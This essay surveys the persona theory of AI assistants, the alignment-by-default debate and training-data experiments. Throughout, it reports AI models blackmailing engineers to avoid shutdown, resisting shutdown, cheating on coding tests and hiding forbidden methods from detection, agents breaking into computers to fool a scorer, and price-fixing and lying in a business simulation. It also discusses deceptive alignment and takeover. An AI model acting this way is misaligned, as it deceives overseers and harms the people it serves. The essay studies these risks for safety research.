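A base model can't serve customers until someone gives it a character to play. In 2021 researchers did this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question. No such assistant existed at the time, so the training text contained no record of how one would behave. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers left this character badly underspecified. Models have been filling the gaps, partly from what people write about AI.

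In a comment under *the void*, its author says that most of the assistant's obvious traits come either from early human choices, some of them thoughtless, or from a model's attempts to fill in what nobody chose. For example, developers trained models to describe themselves as next-word predictors, which the author calls confusing because the network is the simulator and the assistant is only a character it simulates. The author recommends writing a full character who happens to be helpful instead of training for a short list of virtues, since a person who kept saying he had been raised to be "harmless" would make people worry about his upbringing.

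Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, turned these ideas into a theory with two main claims:

- In learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.
- Post-training refines one of those characters, the Assistant, and users of the finished product are mostly dealing with that character.

In this theory, a "persona" is any character that a model simulates in this way. If the theory is right, the Assistant's traits largely explain what the product does, and talking about the Assistant's goals makes sense even if talking about the network's goals doesn't.

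Some of their evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on a MacBook that it doesn't have. Nobody deliberately trained the models to say these things, but we'd expect them to if they had built the Assistant out of human characters. In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training would have made paperclips useful, but they are the standard example in stories about AI takeover.

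Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers can pick out patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or secrecy. Strengthening the features that are active when a model reads about sarcastic people makes the Assistant sarcastic too. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model's behavior resembles the Assistant's. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to mark helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can move a model along this direction, away from the Assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis* mentions normally helpful models that adopted evil alter egos or fed users' delusions, and raises the possibility that another character had taken the Assistant's place.

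A few findings fit the theory less well. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologized and said yes. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues reply that a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better, and that a network can be a bad author in the same way. This is plausible for silly mistakes, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any inhuman behavior could count as bad writing. A much better test would be to look for skilled behavior that no plausible character would show.

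### Whether anything else has goals

The two claims leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and don't choose between them:

| View | What has goals besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The network runs the character as a computer runs a program |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use |
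| Actor | Another humanlike persona who is playing the Assistant |
| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the direction of the story itself |
| Shoggoth | The network, whose goals may be quite alien |

A popular drawing shows the last view as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster with a smiling mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant only while this serves its own ends, and it could stop in an unfamiliar situation. The short argument is usually about something like the shoggoth, while the strongest form of the autocomplete objection is the operating system view.

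The router is the least familiar of these and perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the objection. If developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch persona whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue the goal of holding the user's attention, even though no persona had that goal.

The same mechanism could produce deception even if no persona lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, Bob would be honest about what he knows, so someone who searched every persona for dishonesty would find none.

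### What reinforcement learning changes

The argument that a base model predicts without having goals depends on its output having no consequences during training. Reinforcement learning removes that condition because it scores whole attempts at a task by their results. Training then selects the model's words for their effects, which is how one would try to make an agent.

Enough reward can outweigh what a model learned from human writing. Suppose that a model given a programming task edits the test instead of fixing the program in one attempt out of a hundred. This gets a better score, and each round of training doubles the odds of doing it. After ten rounds the odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the model cheats in 91 percent of attempts. If it had started by cheating once in a million attempts, it would cheat in about half of them after twenty rounds. A trick that is ten thousand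 times rarer in human writing needs only about thirteen more rounds to become equally common. However, a rare trick has to turn up at least once before training can reward it.

Marks and colleagues accept that reward can create goal-directed behavior from nothing. Networks that started out random learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and nobody would call them personas. But a language model already contains machinery for simulating people who pursue goals before post-training begins, so post-training can adapt that machinery instead of building something new. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Most post-training also consists of conversations in which the model should act like a knowledgeable and decent person, and an existing persona can do that.

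The doubling in the example fits this account too, because evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another doubles the odds of the first against the second. Training on an answer could work like evidence about who is speaking, so that rewarding a cheat raises the odds that the Assistant is a character who cheats. Marks and colleagues think this account is too strong as a complete description of post-training but useful as a rough one.

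It matters how much post-training teaches models that is new, and the evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their original training data. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain entirely new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals outside any persona. Training for jobs that no human character has ever done, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once, might also leave more room for such goals.

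### Observations that would tell them apart

If reward mainly selects a persona, models should differ in several ways from what we'd see if it built a separate agent:

| What to observe | Reward selects a persona | Reward builds a separate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of rewarding one act | Other habits of the kind of person who does it | Other ways to score, including ones no such person would use |
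| Text outside any conversation | Plain continuation, as from a base model | The same aims as in conversation |
| Internal features behind plans | Mostly ones the base model used for people | Mostly new ones |
| A task lasting days | Aims drift with what the model reads | Aims hold steady |

So far, the side effects of training support the persona view. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for, the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompt asked for insecure code. This difference would be surprising if training reinforced only the act of writing the code. It makes sense if the act is evidence about character, because writing insecure code on request is a sign of obedience rather than malice.

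The results are less clear outside conversations. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the markers that show a user is speaking. The model treated the request as part of a computer code file and continued the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This counts against a strong shoggoth view.

But they also found an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the model's next task. Heads meant solving an easy problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across fifty versions of this test with different tasks, it consistently favored the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model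 it came from usually gave the two results about even odds.

A pure predictor would give both sides of a fair coin equal probability. The shoggoth view explains the result easily, because the network itself would have acquired preferences. Defenders of the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Either way, the preference affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice, so a developer can't assume that goals are confined to the Assistant character.

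One comparison of models before and after post-training found that fewer than 1 percent of their internal features were new. Marks and colleagues warn that this result may make their theory look stronger than it is, because the features that researchers know how to interpret may be the ones that carry over from the base model. A few new features could also matter a lot if they controlled what the system does.

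There is little direct evidence about long tasks. In an ordinary chat, a person speaks every few lines and keeps the Assistant in its role. An agent that works alone for days reads mostly its own notes, error messages and text from other agents, and any of these can change what kind of character the model is likely to play, as "idiot" did in the earlier example. The Hugging Face attack partly fits both accounts. The agents' efforts to fool the scorer look like a habit that graded training would teach. But some of the agents made sacrifices for the group, which fits a character loyal to its comrades much better than an agent that cares about its own score.

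A commenter on *the void* pointed out that the Assistant, when asked, says it wouldn't resist shutdown, but some models do resist in tests. So the character that training produces may differ from the one the developers described, although clearer instructions alone ended the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

If reward were slowly replacing the persona with something else, the persona should become a worse guide to behavior. Marks and colleagues had no sense of this happening in 2025, although companies greatly expanded post-training that year. But in April 2026 nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, reported that personas were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable. Both accounts are impressions. Researchers could test this by predicting a model's choices from its stated values and checking whether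 the predictions get worse as reinforcement learning continues.

### Building a predictor on purpose

Yoshua Bengio thinks it is worth designing AI systems that predict without acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One of its two parts would produce theories that account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would explicitly track uncertainty, so the system could report several explanations with a probability for each, rather than committing to the one that sounds best. It would also try to explain what people write, whereas a base model imitates it.

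Bengio and his colleagues want to use this system for research and as a guard on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent transfers money or changes a server's settings, for instance, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. Other software would block the action if the estimate was above some limit, so the Scientist AI would need to make good estimates but wouldn't need any goals of its own.

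This would be easy to undo, however. Someone could ask the system which plan is most likely to double a company's profits, feed the plan to a program that carries it out, and ask again when the results come in. The predictor still has no goals, but the loop as a whole is an agent, and companies make money by selling agents. Bengio is among the best-known scientists warning that some AI systems will pursue goals. But he argues that very capable AI doesn't *have* to, which gives people a choice that the short argument tends to leave out.

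### How a simulated agent can do harm

Most companies that sell AI agents let them use email, run programs and spend money. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone defrauded of real money by an AI system will take little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. The same applies when a system plays a character that tries to stay alive. Depending on what the character takes itself to be, it might try to protect the servers it runs on, every copy of the model now in use, or just a saved record of one conversation. Stories about AI systems that turn on people to save themselves are common in the training text, so the model can draw on them when it plays this role.

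Told to maximise profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Perhaps it was playing a ruthless businessman, or perhaps training had taught it to pursue whatever target it was given. Customers would have paid the same prices either way. The short argument requires a system that makes plans and acts on them, and a model that is playing a character and has access to a bank account can do both.

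The persona view changes what developers should worry about. If it is roughly right, a dangerous AI would have motives that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and researchers could look for them with tools that already work on human characters. Because of the risk of resentment, Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as though it had moral status, whether or not it does. Most characters in human writing mind being forced to work, so a model might portray an Assistant that also minds and sabotages its developer. Training it to say that it doesn't mind could make this worse, because the network might represent the Assistant as lying.

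## "It learned from us, so it will be good": the case for alignment by default

Some people find it comforting that a chatbot plays a character drawn from human writing. They reason that most people are decent most of the time, so a machine that has read nearly everything we have written should have learned our decency. People who make this lay objection reject the short argument's premise about misalignment. They accept that companies may build very capable agents, but think an agent that learned from us will have roughly the same goals we do.

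An obvious answer to this objection is that people have also written many cruel things. People worried about AI risk more often reply that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. The expert version of the objection is alignment by default, the claim that ordinary training on human data and feedback will probably produce AI that does what people intend. Its defenders know the more common reply, and they try to explain why training would also make an AI care about human values.

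### Understanding without caring

Yudkowsky once imagined that you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that it proved fairly easy to make an AI with enough common sense to avoid this. He also gives the reply he attributes to Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values rather than understand them.

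The stock reply is logically sound. A con man has to understand very well what his victims value. But he shows only that understanding without caring is possible. The short argument depends on ordinary training producing an AI like him, and the stock reply gives no estimate of how likely that is.

An AI's understanding of human values also supports the optimists' case more than the reply suggests. Barnett notes that GPT-4 can produce plain-language judgements of whether an outcome is good or bad, so developers could use those judgements as a target for another system. That wouldn't make the other system adopt the target as its goal, but people used to worry that nobody could specify an adequate target at all.

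### Three things "aligned" can mean

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions from AI that aligns with intentions, preferences, interests or values. The three outcomes that matter most for this debate are an AI that follows instructions, one that shares human values, and one that stays well behaved when it is far more capable than people.

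Suppose a landlord asks an AI to write a letter that will frighten an elderly tenant into leaving. An AI that follows instructions would write the letter, while one that shares ordinary human values would refuse. We couldn't tell from either response what the AI would do if it managed every building in the country and could outwit anyone who tried to stop it. The argument that AI will be good because it learned from us is about an AI with that much power, but most of the evidence comes from how AIs respond to requests like the landlord's.

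### The case, premise by premise

The optimists' case has four premises:

1. Human text contains norms as well as facts.
2. Training finds those norms early, before anyone rewards the model for pursuing a goal.
3. Post-training selects among them, so developers don't have to build values from nothing.
4. The resulting assistants generalise well to situations their developers didn't cover.

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues in detail that a language model picks up human norms by learning to predict human text. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse implies that there was a standard to break. A model needs to follow these relations to predict conversations well, so it learns them along with the vocabulary. Millions of Reddit posts like one calling taxes dumb teach a model what people resent and how others answer them, even though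 a single such post contains no moral philosophy. The institute calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer.

The essay then suggests that a system whose skill lies in using these norms may not be able to be indifferent to them. If so, the stock reply would fail even on logical grounds. But the con man's skill also lies in using norms, and he is indifferent to them. The essay itself raises a similar difficulty, that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well isn't thereby a saint. It answers that post-training works because the system has this wide knowledge. That is plausible, but it means that whether the system acts like a saint or a villain depends on post-training.

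In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gives a reason to believe the second premise. Neural networks that learn to predict often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as with a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". Wentworth thinks networks learn a simple representation because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict well. He expects the summary for "human" to include human values, much as the summary for "tree" includes branching patterns. He gives about a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

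Timing matters too. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current AIs have to understand concepts like honesty and harmlessness very early. Evolution lacked this advantage. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but they had no concept of genetic fitness that it could have turned into a motive.

### What feedback selects

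Wentworth doubts the third premise. Any feedback is only a stand-in for what people value. If raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer a flattering answer to an honest one in 30 of them, a model that aims at what is good for people is marked wrong on those 30, while a model that aims at the raters' approval is marked right on all 1,000. Training will favor aiming at approval if the model can work out how the raters behave.

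Wentworth hopes that the data might be too noisy for the model to learn the raters' habits. The model would then fall back on the representation of human values it already has, because this predicts the ratings well enough. The data would still have to be good enough to point to human values, and he admits that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the first one succeeds. Multiplied by the first step's 70 percent, that is between 7 and 14 percent. *Alignment By Default* therefore offers a mechanism for the lay objection but gives it only about a one in ten chance of working.

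Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope do believe it. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. Pope's work has also impressed people who worry about AI. He won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, for an essay arguing against one influential account of how AI might escape control, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

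Belrose and Pope, quoted in Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argue that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with rewards, punishments and good examples, and yet most children grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can adjust every connection in a network directly, and they can repeat an experiment as often as they like, wiping the model's memory each time. Belrose and Pope also argue that a secret plan to kill people wouldn't survive training, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the connections, would turn the circuits behind the plan into circuits that improve performance.

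This last argument works only if the plan doesn't improve the model's performance in training. But a model that plans to act freely later may behave well because of that plan, since scoring highly now helps it succeed. Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher, raised a related problem in a comment under Byrnes's post. "The human is happy" and "the human pressed thumbs-up" may be equally simple ideas to a capable model, so a preference for simple ideas wouldn't lead training to the right one.

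A Cosmos Institute essay describes post-training as making some of the base model's existing behaviors more likely and others less likely. It cites research in which a little further training undid a model's alignment and pushed it back towards its base behavior. This suggests that the base model's behaviors survive post-training. Whether that is good news depends on the base model, which the essay says has absorbed the full range of human writing, "including its dark corners".

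The institute also names two findings that would prove it wrong. One is that base models don't become more or less humanlike as the prompt changes. The other is that post-training can align a system that has never seen human data as easily as it aligns a language model. These are fair tests of whether human text helps, but not of whether it helps enough, which is what the two sides disagree about.

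### How well current assistants behave

Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, relies mostly on the fourth premise. He argues that alignment with developers' intentions "is basically happening". As companies have applied more reinforcement learning, the models have become better at doing what developers want rather than stranger.

One of his examples is a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI, in which a model works as a trading agent. One colleague tells it that a merger is about to be announced and mentions the risk of insider trading. Another says everyone is counting on the model. It buys 2,000 shares. Garriga-Alonso compares it to an employee who guesses what his bosses want but can't say aloud. The model almost never made such trades when its standing instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the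 instructions strongly encouraged them.

That is good evidence that the model follows instructions but poor evidence that it shares human values, since someone had to tell it not to break the law. Clear instructions also don't always work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model cheated on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks even when the prompt asked it to say so if a task was infeasible.

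Garriga-Alonso expects critics to answer that the models are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plotting. This was a strong point in 2025, but the Hugging Face attack has since weakened it. Some agents disguised the commands they were running, and hundreds broke into computers to fool a scorer, which no developer intended. But they were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to take over the world.

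The four versions claim quite different things:

| Version | Follows instructions | Shares human values | Well behaved far beyond human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Not his main question | About a 10% chance by this route | About half that in the long run |
| Belrose and Pope | Yes, because control is easy | Training can instil them | Very probably, with a 1% extinction risk |
| Garriga-Alonso | Largely happening already | Models learn good and bad from text | Probably, if each model helps align the next |
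| Cosmos Institute | Usually | Partly, including our faults | Unknown |

### Drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the third premise in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's supplement. They argue that training selects for whatever produces nice behavior, and that many strange drives would produce it under ordinary conditions. Evolution selected people for having children, and people's drives led them to do so until they invented birth control. Similarly, an AI's drives might stop producing helpful behavior once it has better ways to satisfy them.

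Yudkowsky and Soares's most telling example is chatbots that feed users' delusions. A chatbot will say this is harmful if asked, but still do it six hours into a conversation with a vulnerable person. So the stock reply, that a model can know what is good and do something else, describes something that happens. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the model may temporarily lose track of what it knows, which would be a less sinister explanation.

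The Cosmos Institute looks at similar failures and finds them recognizably human. Anthropic's Claude Mythos attacked a program that had rejected its work. In rare cases, it also got an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Employees under pressure also cut corners and hide what they did, and better supervision and incentives often help. But this comparison explains the failures without making them safe. An official who falsifies figures is familiar too, and would still do disastrous harm if he ran every ministry.

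Neither side has ruled out many kinds of failure, so almost any failure can look alien to one reader and like ordinary workplace misconduct to another. It would help if both sides said in advance which failures they expect from the next model.

### From strange motives to doom

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will have strange motives, but denies that doom follows. A strange AI will do strange things in some situations, but it causes a catastrophe only if it does them in situations that matter and they lead to a takeover. Image-recognition software is strange in this sense. It can label a carefully altered picture of a gorilla "school bus", but it still handles most new photographs well.

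Carlsmith traces the argument from strangeness to an older one, in which an AI gains unlimited power and any flaw in its values ruins the future. On that assumption, the AI's values would have to be perfect, and a human with the same power would be frightening too. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Such refusals don't require perfect values, just as an honest person can refuse to lie without a perfect theory of honesty.

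He also answers the comparison with birth control. Evolution never tested how people would behave with modern technology, whereas developers can put a model in thousands of unfamiliar situations and retrain it. And anyone who became more worried when Bing's chatbot threatened its users should become less worried when later chatbots don't.

Soares had already made the main rejoinder in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023): with a powerful enough AI, "you die if you get it wrong" and can't retrain it. Carlsmith accepts that there may be a first time when an AI could succeed in taking over. He wants developers to test a system thoroughly and then give the *same* system more freedom, rather than make it more capable just as it gets that chance. He concedes that this method would fail if an AI deliberately deceived its testers, and that an AI that searches hard for clever plans might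 find a way around its own rules. So his argument defeats the claim that strangeness alone means doom, but safety still depends on developers getting a lot right.

### The problems that current models haven't posed

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, largely accepts the fourth premise. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably even trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a typical person would. But he argues that good behavior now is weak evidence about the third outcome, because researchers have only faced the easy versions of the problem, where they can still read what a model did and judge whether it was bad. They couldn't do that with a system much smarter than they are.

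In early 2024 he had estimated how likely three routes were to end in catastrophe:

| Route | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone creates a misaligned agent | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Only easily detected cases so far |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks builds a misaligned agent | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet |

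The first row supports the optimists, but the second could undermine their third premise. A weak model does best in training by playing a character from human writing, because it plays a superintelligence badly. As the model improves, training may favor characters built from its own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. Nobody has written from experience about being a superintelligence, so human norms may be a weaker guide to how that character would behave.

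Hubinger worries most about the third row. Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a business for years, and a business that lasts needs money, influence and protection from interference. Training an AI to do this work could give it long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to fake good behavior to keep those goals, and once it was faking, training on results would no longer correct them. Belrose and Pope's argument about secret plans fails in this case.

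### Whether the human influence lasts

Byrnes agrees that systems which imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he denies that imitation can lead to superintelligence. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never go far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will. Someone could get them that far only by having them search for whatever actions bring about a chosen result. Either way, the system that becomes superintelligent will pursue results by any available means, and will turn a rule like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

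Byrnes asks what would happen if we sealed millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry with no outside teacher, but he thinks today's models couldn't do the same. He also thinks any process that could sort the models' good ideas from their bad ones over centuries would have to select for results, which would gradually dilute what they had learned from us.

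In the optimists' best answer, a commenter under the post argued that people also pursue results, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that has absorbed something like those instincts might keep them as it learns. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between.

This year's mathematical discoveries make his first alternative harder to defend, since systems built on language models have now gone beyond what people knew. The discoveries don't refute his second alternative, because those systems also had extensive reinforcement learning. The important question now is whether that training is making them ruthless. The assistants' everyday conduct suggests that it mostly isn't, although the Hugging Face attack suggests there are exceptions.

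In 2023, Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay doesn't apply to AI trained very differently from current language models. Belrose declined to go that far, arguing that developers would still adjust the network directly, and that a system that keeps learning after its release isn't obviously harder to align, only less stable in general. Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, still strongly expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough.

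### The premise on which the sides part

Hardly anyone in this debate now denies that models understand human values, and Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso even agree that current assistants behave fairly well. They disagree about whether what a model learned from people will still govern its behaviour after far more training on results, when people can no longer check its work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports widely differing views. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

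Garriga-Alonso answers Leike by proposing a chain in which each aligned model helps supervise and align the next. If each step had a 95 percent chance of working, ten steps in a row would all work about 60 percent of the time. Developers can improve those odds if they notice failures and fix them. Wentworth thought a truly aligned AI would be an excellent choice to design its successor, but that nobody could be sure they had one. An AI that had only learned to look aligned would build a successor that did so more convincingly.

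Hubinger wants to study this before it becomes urgent. He proposes creating models with the faults he fears, including those he expects from training on long tasks, so that researchers can test their methods for detecting and removing faults on models whose faults they already know.

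## Experiments on how training text shapes a model's conduct

If AI behaves well because it learned from us, then changing the text it learns from should change how it behaves. Several groups have tested this by training models on different text and comparing how the models behave. A model that behaves well in situations like those it trained on might still behave badly when someone pushes it to, or once it is far more capable. Most of the experiments test familiar situations, some put models under pressure, and hardly any bear on far more capable models.

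### What models read about AI

People have written a great deal about AI, from stories about HAL 9000 to technical papers on how machines might deceive us. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on such writing come to behave like the AIs it describes. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out about 9 percent of that text to remove most writing about AI. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

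The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

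| Text about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are a problem for the lay objection. AI learns from us, among other things, that AIs turn against people, and the model behaved better when it was trained on less text of this kind. The last row is much more encouraging, because adding a small amount of text about good AIs helped more than removing nearly all text about AI.

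All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on text about good AIs. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away when a model's earlier training text contains plenty of it. They also found that adding the documents about good AIs only in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

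Training on the good documents made the models somewhat less capable. Their average score on seven standard tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. The version trained on the documents throughout dropped 11 points on a test of easy science questions. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much of the decline was due to chance.

This experiment supports the optimists' claim that text can teach good conduct, but it counts against the idea that ordinary text does so by default. It tested only familiar settings. Picking the right answer on a questionnaire is much easier than doing the right thing during a task, and the models were too weak to test as agents. Post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading companies now use heavily.

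### Stories and reasons in larger models

In a 2025 Anthropic test, AI models in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat, so a model working as an agent fell back on what it had read about how AIs behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

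The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked as well with a small fraction of the data.

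These results favor the optimists, and they hold under some pressure, because in the tests the model faces replacement or has a strong goal that it can reach only by cheating. The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues warn about good scores. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

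Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, explain why examples may not be enough. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then trained both to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents said these preferences come from valuing affordable things, and that copy went on to favor cheaper art and transport. The other copy's documents said they come from valuing American things, and that copy took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

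The optimists' third premise is that post-training selects good norms from those a model already knows. The cheese experiment makes this premise seem weaker, because the same approved answers can select very different values. It also suggests teaching the reasons first as a remedy. In two 32-billion-parameter models, training on documents explaining why an AI should accept its own replacement, then on example conversations, cut harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither step alone reduced them nearly as much. This test also put the models under pressure, but someone had to write down the right reasons, so it supports the view that alignment can be achieved with effort, not that it happens by default.

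### How narrow bad training spreads

The best-known evidence for the pessimists is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, to unrelated conversations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's answer had a security flaw and came with no explanation. The trained model suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was fed up with her husband. It gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of harmless questions, while the original model gave none. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

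Text other than code can produce the effect too. Other researchers got rates of up to 40 percent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues even produced it with lists of numbers, often including ones like 666, written by a model that had been told to be evil. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on how a company does its post-training.

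Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on twelve open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the friend down with a gun.

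Only two of the twelve models showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two were DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and a newer Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. These results are some of the little evidence about more capable models, and they suggest that larger models are more prone to the problem.

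Researchers disagree about how easy the effect is to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded that stopping early wouldn't be a simple fix, but they studied a model with 32 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Stopping early helps only developers who are already checking for misalignment.

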